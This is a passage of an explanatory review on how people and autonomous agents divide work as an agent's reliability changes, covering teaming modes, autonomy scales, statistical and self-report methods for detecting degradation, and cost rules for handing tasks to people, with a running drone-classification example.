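# Changing how people and autonomous agents share work as the agents' reliability varies

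## Four working relationships between people and agents

A human–agent team is a group of people and autonomous agents working towards a shared goal. An *agent* is a software system or robot that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without step-by-step human control, such as a surveillance drone that plans its own flight path or a program that searches the web, runs code and writes up what it finds. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) distinguish such systems from ordinary automation, which does a narrow job that its designers laid out in advance. They point out that a pilot can treat an autopilot as one more control because its function is rigid and easy to verify. An autonomous drone flying as the pilot's wingman is harder to predict, because it has some authority to direct its own actions and may meet situations that nobody designed it for.

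That freedom makes it difficult to divide work permanently between people and the agent. An agent's *reliability* is the probability that it does a given kind of task correctly under given conditions, and conditions change. A drone that classifies vehicles well in clear weather may do badly in fog, with a damaged camera, or when it encounters an unfamiliar type of vehicle. Close supervision wastes a person's time on a clear day but may be essential an hour later if conditions have changed.

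In an example with invented numbers, a drone agent guards a small military base and classifies contacts (the people, vehicles and aircraft that its sensors detect). It misclassifies 2% of them in good conditions and 10% when it degrades. Each uncorrected error costs 100 units. A person misclassifies 4% and costs 3 units more in labour per contact than the agent, and checking one of the agent's results costs 1 unit. Without supervision, the agent therefore costs an expected 2 units per contact in errors when it works well and 10 when it has degraded, while the person costs 7 (4 in errors and 3 in extra labour). Over 100 contacts, half in each condition, the total is 600 units if the agent does all the work and 700 if the person does. Switching to the person exactly when the agent degrades would reduce the total to 450, not counting the cost of detecting the change and handing over the work.

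The team can move the task, or leave it with the agent and change the amount of *monitoring*, the human attention given to the agent's work. A person may approve actions beforehand, watch them as they happen or check the results afterwards. The working relationship between a person and an agent at a given time is their *mode*, and changing the mode usually changes the monitoring too.

### The four modes

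Van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019) at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, addressed this problem for military teams. They observe that most agents can do their task without help or control in some circumstances but perform worse or malfunction in others. They conclude that a team should be able to revise both the *task allocation* and the mode as the situation changes. Task allocation is the assignment of a particular task to a person or an agent, and it is dynamic when the team revises it during the work. The researchers list four possible modes.

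In *parallel performance*, people and agents each find, organise and carry out their own tasks, coordinating with one another but needing no assistance. The drone chooses which stretch of perimeter to watch and classifies what it sees there while the base commander does other work. Because every member is assumed to manage without help, nobody has the job of noticing trouble. The commander only has to coordinate with the drone, for example by telling it that a friendly convoy is due at noon.

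Under *management by exception*, the agent also works alone and finds its own tasks until it needs help or directions. It may then ask a supervisor or colleague, or a teammate may notice a breakdown and offer help unasked. The commander therefore has to stay available, and also has to see enough of the drone's work to recognise a breakdown that the drone has not detected, which is harder.

*Training* is the mode for an agent that is still learning the task, the team's goal, its teammates and its own role. The agent needs constant feedback and monitoring. A person has to notice its errors and correct them in a way the agent can learn from. Van Diggelen and colleagues do not specify who picks the tasks, though a trainer would normally want to, since choosing exercises is part of teaching.

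An agent in *tasking* can perform a task it is given but cannot work out what to do next, because it lacks an understanding of the team's goal, its surroundings, its role or its teammates. A person therefore chooses every task. A drone, for example, sits idle if its commander forgets to issue the next order. The agent may still be excellent at its tasks, and the definition does not cover who watches for errors.

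The definitions refer to "team members" throughout, so a person or an agent can fill either role. A new watch officer can be the trainee, and an agent can be the colleague that notices a person's breakdown and offers help. Van Diggelen and colleagues also see collaboration changing as robots become better at making their own plans. It shifts from traditional tasking towards dynamic allocation, shared initiative and work agreements, which are explicit constraints on what an agent must or must not do.

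Allocation and mode can change separately. In the drone example, if the commander takes over classification from a degraded drone, the allocation changes. The drone may still fly its patrols and point its cameras in parallel performance, because nothing is wrong with its flying. If the drone keeps classifying while the commander checks its results, only the mode changes.

### Why the modes do not form a ladder

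Tasking is for an agent that lacks information about what the team needs next, and training is for an agent that has not finished learning. An agent can have either shortcoming without the other, so the definitions do not support ranking the four relationships by independence, with parallel performance at the top and training or tasking at the bottom, or expecting a failing agent to move down that ranking step by step.

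A drone that classifies contacts with a 2% error rate but cannot tell which sector to search next should work under tasking, and the commander hardly needs to check its classifications. If another drone plans its patrols well but misclassifies one contact in ten, giving it orders would not lower its error rate. A fall in reliability is therefore a reason to switch from parallel performance to closer supervision, or to give the task to a person, but not a reason to start tasking.

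Training is the right response to only some falls in reliability. Feedback may fix the problem if the drone fails because a new type of vehicle has appeared, but not if there is mud on the lens. The modes can also overlap, since a newly delivered drone may need a person both to correct its work and to assign it each job. Van Diggelen and colleagues neither describe such combinations nor exclude them.

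### The base-protection prototype

To try out their ideas, van Diggelen and colleagues built a demonstration in which a swarm of drones guards a military compound. Everything outside the control room, including the compound, the drones and the possible threats, is simulated in Gazebo, a robot simulator. The base commander sits in front of three large displays with a touch tablet, a microphone and speakers. A software layer called SAIL (Social Artificial Intelligence Layer) runs between the commander and the drones and adds teamwork functions to machines that were built only to do a task.

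When the drones encounter no problems, the screens are nearly empty. The commander sees a round avatar that represents the swarm and accepts speech, typed messages and touch. When something important happens, such as a suspicious contact appearing, the screens show more information, including each drone's camera feed, and the commander and the drones decide together how to classify the contact. Once they have decided, the feeds close and the screens are nearly empty again.

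Three software modules control interruptions to the commander. The first scores each event for relevance. A potentially hostile contact ranks above a friendly civilian one, and anything the commander has asked about ranks high. The second estimates how busy the commander is and what the commander already knows. The third combines these results to determine whether to pass the information on, and whether to use text or voice. The aim is to balance the value of the information against the mental load of receiving it.

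This is management by exception, as van Diggelen and colleagues call it, and the prototype shows none of the other three modes. It also concentrates on one of the two ways an exception can come to light. The screens open when the software rates an event as relevant or the commander requests them, but not when the drones become less reliable, which leaves a blind spot. If the degraded drone of the running example mistakes a hostile vehicle for a civilian one, the event scores low on relevance and the screens may well stay empty. Empty screens mean that the drones have reported nothing important, which is reassuring only to the extent that the drones classify correctly.

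The other way, relying on a teammate to notice the breakdown, is weak for a related reason. Van Diggelen and colleagues acknowledge that in normal conditions the commander has a low workload but also low situation awareness, meaning a limited grasp of what is going on and what is likely to happen next. The commander has to regain that grasp quickly when an anomaly appears. Someone who has been looking at an avatar for hours is poorly placed to notice that the classifications have started to go wrong.

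As a proof of concept, the demonstration shows that the software can be built and that its parts work together. Van Diggelen and colleagues report no trial comparing it with another arrangement, and they list validation methods among their future work. TNO later rebuilt the software, SAIL, from the ground up as a second version (TNO, 2021).

### What the definitions leave open

The definitions of the four modes are not enough to run a real team. Van Diggelen and colleagues give no threshold, so it is unclear how far reliability must fall before parallel performance becomes unsafe. They also do not state the conditions for switching between modes or who has the authority to switch. They ask for "constant" monitoring during training but do not quantify it. A commander could take that to mean checking every classification, at 1 unit each, or glancing at a video feed all day. Checking every classification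 would take 100 units over 100 contacts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the error rate and on how many errors a check catches, and the definitions include neither.

They draw mainly on work about other reasons for changing a team's arrangements. Their source for the idea that the working relationship should vary is *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, in which Goodrich, McLain and colleagues drew on four experiments and suggested adapting the type of autonomy to changes in the environment and in workload. Lyons and colleagues describe a similar tradition, adaptive automation, in which a machine takes over a function when it detects a change in the person, for example physiological signs of overload. A failing drone calls for the opposite change, with the person taking over work from the machine.

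The general principle that the division of work should be adjustable has broader support. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reviewed 104 empirical studies of teams of people and AI systems and concluded that teaming works best when, among other things, people can adjust autonomy and delegation from one phase of a task to the next. They did not grade the quality of the individual studies, because the methods differed too much to be judged by a single standard. They also did not test the four modes described here.

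*Developing effective and resilient human-agent teamwork using team design patterns*, a companion article by van Diggelen, Neerincx and colleagues (2019), proposed a library of reusable descriptions of how a team can organise itself. Designers would consult the library while building an agent, and agents could use it during operations to adapt when problems arise. A pattern in such a library could include the conditions for a switch, which would partly remedy their absence from the four short definitions.

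### Fixed lists, levels and roles

Attempts to divide work between people and machines long predate agents. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control that contained a list of 11 statements about what people and machines do better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reproduces the list in full. Six statements name abilities in which people surpassed the machines of the day: detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing and recalling large amounts of information over long periods, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. The other five name abilities in which machines were ahead: applying force quickly and precisely, doing repetitive routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including computation),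 and doing many things at once. Taken literally, the list implies that designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people.

The list puts perceiving patterns on the human side, but this is now out of date. In the running example, the drone at its best is twice as accurate as the person. Fitts and his co-authors did warn that nobody could foresee what future machines would do. Another criticism matters more for agents whose reliability varies. De Winter and Dodou report that many critics faulted the list for leaving out dynamic allocation, because either a person or a computer could do many tasks acceptably, and a designer need not assign those tasks permanently.

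De Winter and Dodou nevertheless defend the list. They treat it as a scientific theory that captures the main regularity of automation, that a function should go to the machine if the machine surpasses the person. In their view, later and more detailed models, including models of dynamic allocation, tend to apply only to narrow areas, and many have been tested only in the laboratory. The drone example partly supports their position. Comparing the person with the agent gives the right answer at any given moment. The agent should do the work while it errs 2% of the time, and the person should take over once the agent errs 10% of the time. The mistake is to make the comparison only once, at the design stage, and then keep the result.

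Dekker and Woods, as summarised by de Winter and Dodou, reject even the comparison between people and computers. They hold that neither has fixed strengths and weaknesses, because giving a function to a machine changes what the people around it can do. The commander with the empty screens is an example. A 4% error rate for somebody who has been doing the classifying may not apply to somebody who has just been called back to it.

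A second approach replaces the two columns with degrees. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of the remote control of underwater vehicles, set out a scale of ten levels of automation. In the 2000 wording by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, the person does everything at level 1. At level 5 the computer carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. From level 7 the computer acts first. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, does so only if asked at level 8, and only if it chooses to at level 9. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person. The 2000 paper also applied the levels separately to gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, so one system can be at several levels at once.

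Naval experts seem to want exactly that. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), from a newer TNO project, describes two interfaces for supervising a fleet of uncrewed boats. In one, the system proposed tasks and the person chose among them; in the other, the person set goals and the system generated and executed the tasks. Two naval experts worked through a scenario of rising urgency, and neither preferred the same interface throughout. The team then designed a mixed version, in which the system gathers and interprets information largely on its own but needs human approval for safety-critical actions. Two further experts confirmed that the preferred level of autonomy differs from one step of a decision to the next. Four experts are too few to settle the matter. The mixed design also bases human approval on how sensitive an action is and doesn't provide for a system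 that has become less reliable.

The most influential scheme for present-day AI agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), defines five levels by the user's role. An *operator* does the planning and calls on the agent for help. A *collaborator* plans and works alongside the agent and can take over at any point. A *consultant* supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads. An *approver* becomes involved only when the agent is stuck or needs approval. An *observer* can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses these roles to grade agents that companies build for themselves, with stricter controls at higher levels, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes them in its compendium of definitions.

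Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from what the agent is capable of. A highly capable agent may have to consult its user before every action, and a mediocre one may run unattended on simple jobs. So when the drone's error rate climbs from 2% to 10%, its autonomy stays at the level its designers chose until somebody changes it. To find a suitable level, Feng and colleagues propose assisted evaluation. Evaluators run the agent on a set of tasks with no user involvement, then add approvals, then consultation and so on, until it reaches a chosen success rate. The procedure is only a sketch, and it could take five rounds. The same drone could well get one level when tested in clear weather and another in fog.

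The four modes correspond only loosely to these schemes. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) relates its own levels to approximate ranges on the ten-level scale, and the modes also fit ranges better than single numbers.

| Mode | Fixed list (1951) | Ten levels of automation (1978) | User roles (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel performance | Nearest match: each side does what it does best, but the split never changes | 7 to 9 | Collaborator, though the agent needs less help than that role assumes |
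| Management by exception | No counterpart | 7 to 9 in normal running; 5 or lower once a person joins the decision | Approver when the agent asks; no counterpart when a teammate steps in unasked |
| Training | No counterpart: abilities are taken as settled | 5 if the trainer approves each action; 7 if the trainer checks each result | No counterpart, though collaborator and consultant agents may need a training period |
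| Tasking | Partial match: judgement for the person, routine work for the machine | 1 for choosing the task; 7 or higher for doing it | Operator |

Parallel performance and management by exception look the same on the ten-level scale as long as nothing goes wrong. The scale records who decides and who is told about the decision, but the two modes differ in whether somebody is standing by to help. This difference is the important one for a drone that may degrade without any outward sign.

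## Detecting that an agent's reliability has changed

A drone can start to misclassify contacts without flying any differently, so its commander needs evidence beyond how it flies. That evidence can come from the recorded outcomes of the drone's work, signs of trouble during the work, and the drone's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. Recorded outcomes measure reliability most directly but usually arrive last.

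### Recorded outcomes

Detecting a change in an agent's reliability requires a record of whether each result was right. The commander may check a classification, which costs 1 unit, or may learn the truth later, such as when a vehicle classified as civilian turns out to be hostile. The simplest measure to calculate from this record is a moving success rate, the share of correct results among the most recent tasks.

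Choosing how many tasks to include is difficult. With a window of 10 contacts, a single error makes the drone's error rate look like 10%. If the true rate is 2%, 18% of such windows still contain at least one error, and if the rate has risen to 10%, 35% contain none. A window of 100 contacts gives a steadier estimate, but it still includes many older results long after reliability drops. Fifty contacts after the drone's error rate rises from 2% to 10%, the window shows an average of only 6%.

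The *cumulative-sum test*, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running score instead of using a window. The score measures how much better the recent results fit a degraded agent than a healthy one. An error is five times as likely from a drone with a 10% error rate as from one with a 2% rate, so each error adds ln(0.10/0.02) = 1.61 to the score. A correct result is slightly less likely from the degraded drone (0.90 against 0.98), so each one subtracts 0.085. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 4. The score never goes below zero, because otherwise a long run of correct results would delay the alarm after a later fault.

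Suppose the score is at zero when the drone makes an error, which raises it to 1.61. Four correct results lower it to 1.27, and a second error raises it to 2.88. Five more correct results lower it to 2.45, and a third error raises it to 4.06, which sets off the alarm. Three errors within 12 contacts are therefore enough to trigger it. With one more correct result between the first and third errors, the score would have reached only 3.98, just below the alarm threshold.

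After a real drop to 10%, the score rises by an average of 0.084 per contact, so the alarm should take very roughly 50 checked contacts. An exact calculation, starting from a score of zero, gives an average of 43. A healthy drone also makes three errors close together now and then, and it sets off a false alarm about once every 1,770 contacts. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays the detection of a real drop.

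| Alarm threshold | Average number of checked contacts before the alarm, after a drop to 10% | Average number of checked contacts between false alarms, at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31 | 570 |
| 4 | 43 | 1,770 |
| 5 | 56 | 5,200 |

Raising the threshold by one point adds about 12 contacts of delay and makes false alarms about three times rarer. If errors come to light too late to correct, using the degraded drone loses 3 more units per contact than using a person, so a delay of 43 contacts adds a loss of about 130 units. A false alarm loses 5 units for every contact that a person then classifies in place of a healthy drone. A team whose drone degrades often should therefore accept a lower threshold than one whose drone rarely does. These delays count only checked contacts, so a commander who checks one contact in five would wait about 215 contacts rather than 43.

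The test works best for the drop in reliability it was designed to detect. If the error rate rises only to 5%, the score has almost no tendency to climb, and the alarm takes about 156 contacts on average. That delay is tolerable here because a drone with a 5% error rate costs 5 units per contact, which is still less than the 7 units for a person. A moving rate estimates the current error rate, which the score does not, so a team might well keep both.

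Mistakes by the checker do more damage. A person who misjudges 4% of contacts, like the one in the example, would disagree with a healthy drone about nearly 6% of them. If the team counted every disagreement as a drone error, the test would raise a false alarm about every 110 contacts. The team needs either a more reliable way to establish the truth than a second opinion, or a test that accounts for the checker's error rate.

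### What average accuracy leaves out

Two agents with the same success rate can be very different to work with. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, 2026) uses "reliability" for these differences, a broader meaning than the probability of doing a task correctly. It defines twelve metrics in four groups. Consistency is whether repeated runs turn out the same way, and robustness is whether performance holds up when conditions change. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results, and safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm follows.

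Their measure of consistent outcomes captures differences that average accuracy misses. They run each task several times, take the share of successes *p*, and compute (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always passes half of its tasks and always fails the other half scores 1, while an agent with an even chance on every task scores 0, although both are 50% accurate. A team can learn which tasks to keep from the first agent, but can't do this with the second. Inconsistency also makes a change harder to detect, since an agent may fail a task it passed yesterday even if its reliability hasn't changed.

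Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of 165 assistant jobs that involve web browsing and file handling, and from 26 simulated customer-service cases. Overall reliability improved only slightly, far less than accuracy did, and outcome consistency stayed low for every model. Most models coped well when the researchers made their tools fail, but many did worse when they reworded the same instruction. A fall in an agent's success rate may therefore be caused by how people phrase their requests. The study used one software set-up for each set of tasks, and other set-ups could give different results.

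### A degradation that ordinary tests missed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that intermittently lowered the quality of answers from its Claude language models in August and September 2025. From 5 August, some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but a routine change in how the company spread traffic across servers raised the share to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. A second fault, introduced on 25 August, corrupted some output, for example by putting Thai characters in an answer to an English question. The third, a compiler bug, sometimes removed the most probable next word from the model's options.

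Users started complaining in early August. The complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback, and Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, around three weeks after the first fault. It reversed the change behind the output corruption on 2 September and fixed the routing on 4 September, a month after the problem began. It made the last reversal related to the compiler bug on 12 September or soon after, and the routing fix took until 16 September to reach most platforms.

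Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released changes to small groups first. By its account, the evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final result may still pass. The evaluations were also noisy, and privacy rules limited the engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause.

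Averaging hid the first fault as well. It misrouted 0.8% of requests, so even if all of those had failed, the model's overall failure rate would have risen by less than one percentage point. But the routing was "sticky", meaning that a user who reached a wrong server was likely to be sent there again, and for that user the decline could be large. Separate records for each server would probably have revealed the fault sooner than one overall success rate. For the same reason, a commander with several drones should keep a separate score for each.

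Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and promising to run them continuously on live systems. Quality fell again in spring 2026, this time in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and in some related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes in the software around the model. On 4 March the company reduced the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept discarding the agent's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. It had undone all three changes by 20 April.

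Again, staff could not reproduce the problem at first, either through their own use or with evaluations. The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of evaluations revealed a 3% drop on one of them. Drops of that size are easy to miss, because if an agent passes 70% of tasks, its score on a random sample of 500 has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Customers still noticed, and Fortune (2026) reported that some had cancelled subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". The agent that people rely on consists of a model and the software around it, so a team that only watches for new model versions can miss a change in the software.

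### Signs of trouble during the work

Some evidence that an agent's reliability has changed appears before anyone knows whether its task has succeeded. Hospitals combine vital signs such as pulse and temperature into a score of how ill a patient is. In *Robot Vitals and Robot Health*, Ramesh, Stolkin and Chiou (2022) applied the same idea to a wheeled robot that drives itself to a goal. They selected five "vitals", each reflecting a way driving can go wrong.

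| Vital | Trouble it can reveal | What raises the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Change in distance to the goal | The robot is stuck or heading the wrong way | The distance stops shrinking steadily |
| Vertical jerk | Rough ground may tip the robot over | Sudden jolts |
| Growth in position error | The wheels turn but the robot stays put | Two position estimates keep drifting apart, with the maximum score after 5 seconds |
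| Speed | The robot has halted or is running too fast | About 3 seconds near standstill or above 1 metre per second |
| Laser scanner noise | The robot's picture of its surroundings is poor | Noise well above the level that the navigation software tolerates |

Ramesh and colleagues use a formula to convert each vital into a number between 0 and 1, which they treat as the probability that the robot is "suffering". They set the formulas by hand after preliminary experiments. They add the numbers with equal weights and rescale the total to get an overall probability, *P*. The robot's health over a period is the sum of *P* log *P* at each moment, which is the negative of information entropy. Health is zero when nothing is wrong and becomes negative as problems increase.

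The formula gives a robot that is certain to be impaired the same score as a perfectly healthy one, because *P* log *P* is lowest when *P* is about 0.37 and returns to zero when *P* reaches 1. The overall probability comes close to 1 only if nearly all the vitals are bad at once, which may explain why this flaw did not spoil the trials. An alarm based directly on *P* would avoid the problem.

In simulation, Ramesh and colleagues added laser noise, uneven ground or both, and ran 15 trials at each level of difficulty. Average health was lower when the robot took longer to reach the goal, with a rank correlation of −0.93 (−1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). They also ran 14 trials at each of three levels on a real robot, using only four of the vitals, and found a correlation of −0.77. The real robot failed to finish five of its trials, and its health dropped below −1.4 when it got stuck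 or failed.

These correlations are strong partly because the vitals and the completion time measure some of the same things. A robot that has stopped scores badly on speed and progress and also takes longer to arrive. Ramesh and colleagues did not test an alarm threshold or count false alarms, but their results suggest that some false alarms would occur. In the easiest condition on the real robot, health dipped for about ten seconds while the robot correctly slowed down to plan a way around obstacles.

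In *Robot Health Indicator*, Ramesh, Englund and colleagues (2023) later had eight operators try a coloured health bar based on these measurements. Each drove a simulated robot with and without the bar while also comparing pairs of rotated shapes on a second screen. With the bar, the operators had manual control for 65% of the time that the robot was unhealthy, compared with 45% without it. Their accuracy on the shapes fell from 95% to 90%, probably because the bar was one more thing to watch. Three of the eight thought that the colours sometimes did not match the robot's state. In *Robot triage and variable autonomy for Human-Robot teaming*, Ramesh (2025) experimented with several robots and reports that a later design improved performance without adding to the operators' mental workload.

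The drone that guards the base could mistake hostile vehicles for civilian ones while all five of its vitals look normal. Its designers would need signs related to vision, such as blurred images or poor light. Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2023), in *Compensating for Sensing Failures via Delegation in Human–AI Hybrid Systems*, used conditions of this kind in simulated driving. They trained a software manager to choose between a human and an autonomous driver when either one's sensing might fail in conditions such as fog or darkness. The manager learned from the outcomes of whole journeys which driver to use, and it avoided collisions whenever at least one of them could handle the conditions.

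Fog is a warning sign that can be detected before the drone makes any errors, whereas a record of outcomes can reveal a problem only after errors occur. But a person or a training process must already have linked fog to failure. An unfamiliar type of vehicle on a clear day would trigger no warning, because it matches no known sign of trouble.

### The agent's own estimate

Asking an agent how confident it is takes little effort and gives an immediate answer. The answer is useful if it is *calibrated* and *discriminates*. It is calibrated if the reported confidence matches the agent's accuracy, so that the agent is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates if the agent reports more confidence when it is right than when it is wrong. A drone that reports 98% confidence in every classification is calibrated in clear weather, when it is right 98% of the time, but its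 reports don't help find the 2% that are wrong. If it still reports 98% in fog, when it is right 90% of the time, it is also overconfident by 8 points.

Researchers usually measure discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 50% is no better than guessing. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports that most of the language models it tested on short programming tasks beat chance by this measure, though all were overconfident. Experience of failure only partly corrected the overconfidence. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine paid tasks, chosen so that each model could do about half, and told them the result of each attempt. By the ninth task, every model still predicted success more than half the time.

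Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every step of repairing real software. Only four were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than after the first step, though the researchers had expected predictions to improve as the work progressed. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

The gap between estimated and actual success was wider on harder software tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had each of three models review solutions to 100 tasks and estimate the chance that they worked. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated 73% on average, when the true success rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% against a true rate of 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% against 27%. The models' scores for distinguishing working solutions from failing ones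 were between 51% and 58%, close to guessing.

Drops in confidence during the work were not a much better warning. Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell in 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's attempts and 97% of Claude's, but by similar amounts in attempts that later succeeded and in those that failed. A commander who stepped in whenever confidence fell would interrupt many attempts that would have succeeded. Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered confidence in good and bad solutions almost equally, so it did not help to separate them.

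Newer models have improved unevenly. Rabanser and colleagues found that the newer models they tested were noticeably better calibrated. Discrimination generally improved in the customer-service cases but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. *Blind Spots* (2026) compares models' predictions before starting command-line tasks with the actual results. All the models were overconfident, by 13 to 41 percentage points, and the smaller ones tended to be more overconfident.

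*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to the case of a degrading drone. It used simulated household robots to test eight current models, including versions of GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 100 tasks such as finding bread, eating it and lying down. The simulator sometimes made an action fail without an error message, or undid earlier progress by making the robot drop what it was holding. Late in the tasks, the models overestimated how much they had completed by 11 to 22 percentage points, and they often missed setbacks altogether. For example, one model inferred from its empty hand that it had finished the bread, although the bread was visible on the floor.

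The models' confidence still contained some information. When Yang and colleagues asked the models what they had completed so far, discrimination ranged from 63% to 93%. When asked whether the latest action had helped, done nothing or caused a setback, every model did worse, with discrimination ranging from 53% to 83%. A commander could reasonably use reports of this quality to decide which results to check first, but a lack of reported doubts would not prove that nothing has changed.

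Training can make the reports more useful. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that rewards a language-model agent for stating confidence that matches how its tasks turn out. In text-based simulations, this produced a usable early warning without lowering the agent's success rate. The agent mainly learned which tasks it was likely to fail, and much less about which attempts at a given task would go wrong. A loss of reliability is a difference between attempts at the same kind of task, so detecting it depends on the ability that improved less. For example, a drone trained this way might learn that distant vehicles are hard to classify but fail to detect that its lens is muddy today.

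People can also correct the reports afterwards. Yang and colleagues fitted a simple formula that converts each model's stated confidence into a more realistic figure, which reduced the calibration error for all eight models. But such a formula depends on past results. If the commander's team fits it while the drone errs 2% of the time and the error rate then rises to 10%, its figures will be too high until somebody checks enough new classifications to refit it.

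## Deciding who should do a task

An estimate of the agent's error rate becomes useful when the team compares it with the person's. The person should take over a task when

(agent's error rate − person's error rate) × cost of an error > extra cost of the person's time

The left side is what the team expects to save through fewer errors. Under this rule, the drone keeps the task at a 2% error rate, because it costs 2 units per contact and the person costs 7. At a 10% error rate, the drone costs 10 units, so the person takes over. The boundary is a drone error rate of 7%, which is 3 percentage points above the person's 4%. When an error costs 100 units, those 3 points of accuracy are worth the person's 3 units of labour.

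A drone with a 6% error rate should therefore keep the task even though the person is more accurate. The boundary depends heavily on the stakes. It would fall to 4.3% if each error meant a loss of 1,000 units, and rise to 19% if the loss were 20. It also depends on the person's error rate. If the commander really errs 8% of the time, the boundary is 11%, and even the degraded drone should keep the task. The team needs records of both the person's and the agent's results on the kind of task in question.

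Transferring work also takes briefing and lost time. Suppose these add up to a loss of 30 units per transfer. Replacing the degraded drone saves 3 units per contact, so the switch is worthwhile only if the drone stays degraded for more than 10 contacts, or more than 20 if the team also counts the switch back. Fuchs and colleagues trained a software manager to choose between a human and an autonomous driver, and they represented the burden of transfers by penalising the manager for frequent changes during training. They also assumed that both drivers stayed alert and ready to take control, which makes a transfer look easier than it would be on a real road.

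### One worker or two

The rule gives each task to one party. The person could instead check the agent's results, or the two could work on a task together, for instance with the agent advising and the person deciding. Experiments on such combinations give mixed results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes, mostly from studies of older, non-generative AI. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever party did better alone.

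Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, recount that human-AI combinations outperformed the better of the two working alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the human was stronger, but fell short by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. By that pattern, a commander who weighs in on every classification would probably make the results worse when the drone errs 2% of the time and somewhat better when it errs 10% of the time.

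*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same team, repeats the analysis for generative AI. AI agents searched the literature, screened it and extracted 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, because most of the experiments did not measure the AI's performance alone. Results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to how any particular human-AI team will perform. The researchers audited the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

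Teams of a person and an AI did better when they divided the labour, for example by handling different sub-tasks. This exploratory finding fits with allocating tasks instead of sharing each one, although the experiments with divided labour may have differed in other ways. The amount by which teams fell short of their better member working alone probably overstates what a real team could gain from allocation, because a researcher identifies the better member after seeing the results, but a commander has to choose beforehand.

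Afroogh and colleagues propose choosing the AI's role by a task's risk and complexity. The AI would work alone on simple, low-risk tasks, assist on harder ones, and act as a critic of human decisions where both risk and complexity are high. That could help with the initial allocation of tasks. But a muddy lens makes a drone less reliable at classifying vehicles without making the task itself riskier or more complex, so the scheme would not by itself prompt a change in who does the task.

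### When some errors cost more than others

A drone that mistakes a hostile vehicle for a civilian one does more damage than one that raises a false alarm. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) weighs misses and false alarms separately in software that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. The paper sets the penalty at 100 for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a decision by an expert. If the expert is always right, the software should pass a "safe" prediction to the expert whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, but a "too warm" prediction only when that chance exceeds 33%.

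Real experts make mistakes, so Yu and colleagues also worked out how accurate the expert has to be. Handing over a set of cases raises overall accuracy only if the expert is more accurate than the software *on those cases*. In their data, the expert's calculated break-even accuracy was about 93%, and the measured one was between 90% and 95%.

They then compared two ways of choosing which days to hand over. One used only the software's confidence, and the other combined six warning signals to estimate the risk of error. The combined estimate ranked errors slightly better but led to a higher cost on 1,208 test days, 0.567 per day against 0.416. Small mistakes in the estimated risk matter a great deal when the threshold is as low as 1%, and the combined estimate sent 44% of days to the expert, compared with 31% using confidence alone. Across 12 other prediction models, each method did better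 in half the cases. A team with a well-calibrated agent may need only the agent's stated confidence, but current language models are overconfident, so that condition is hard to meet.

### Learning which cases to hand over

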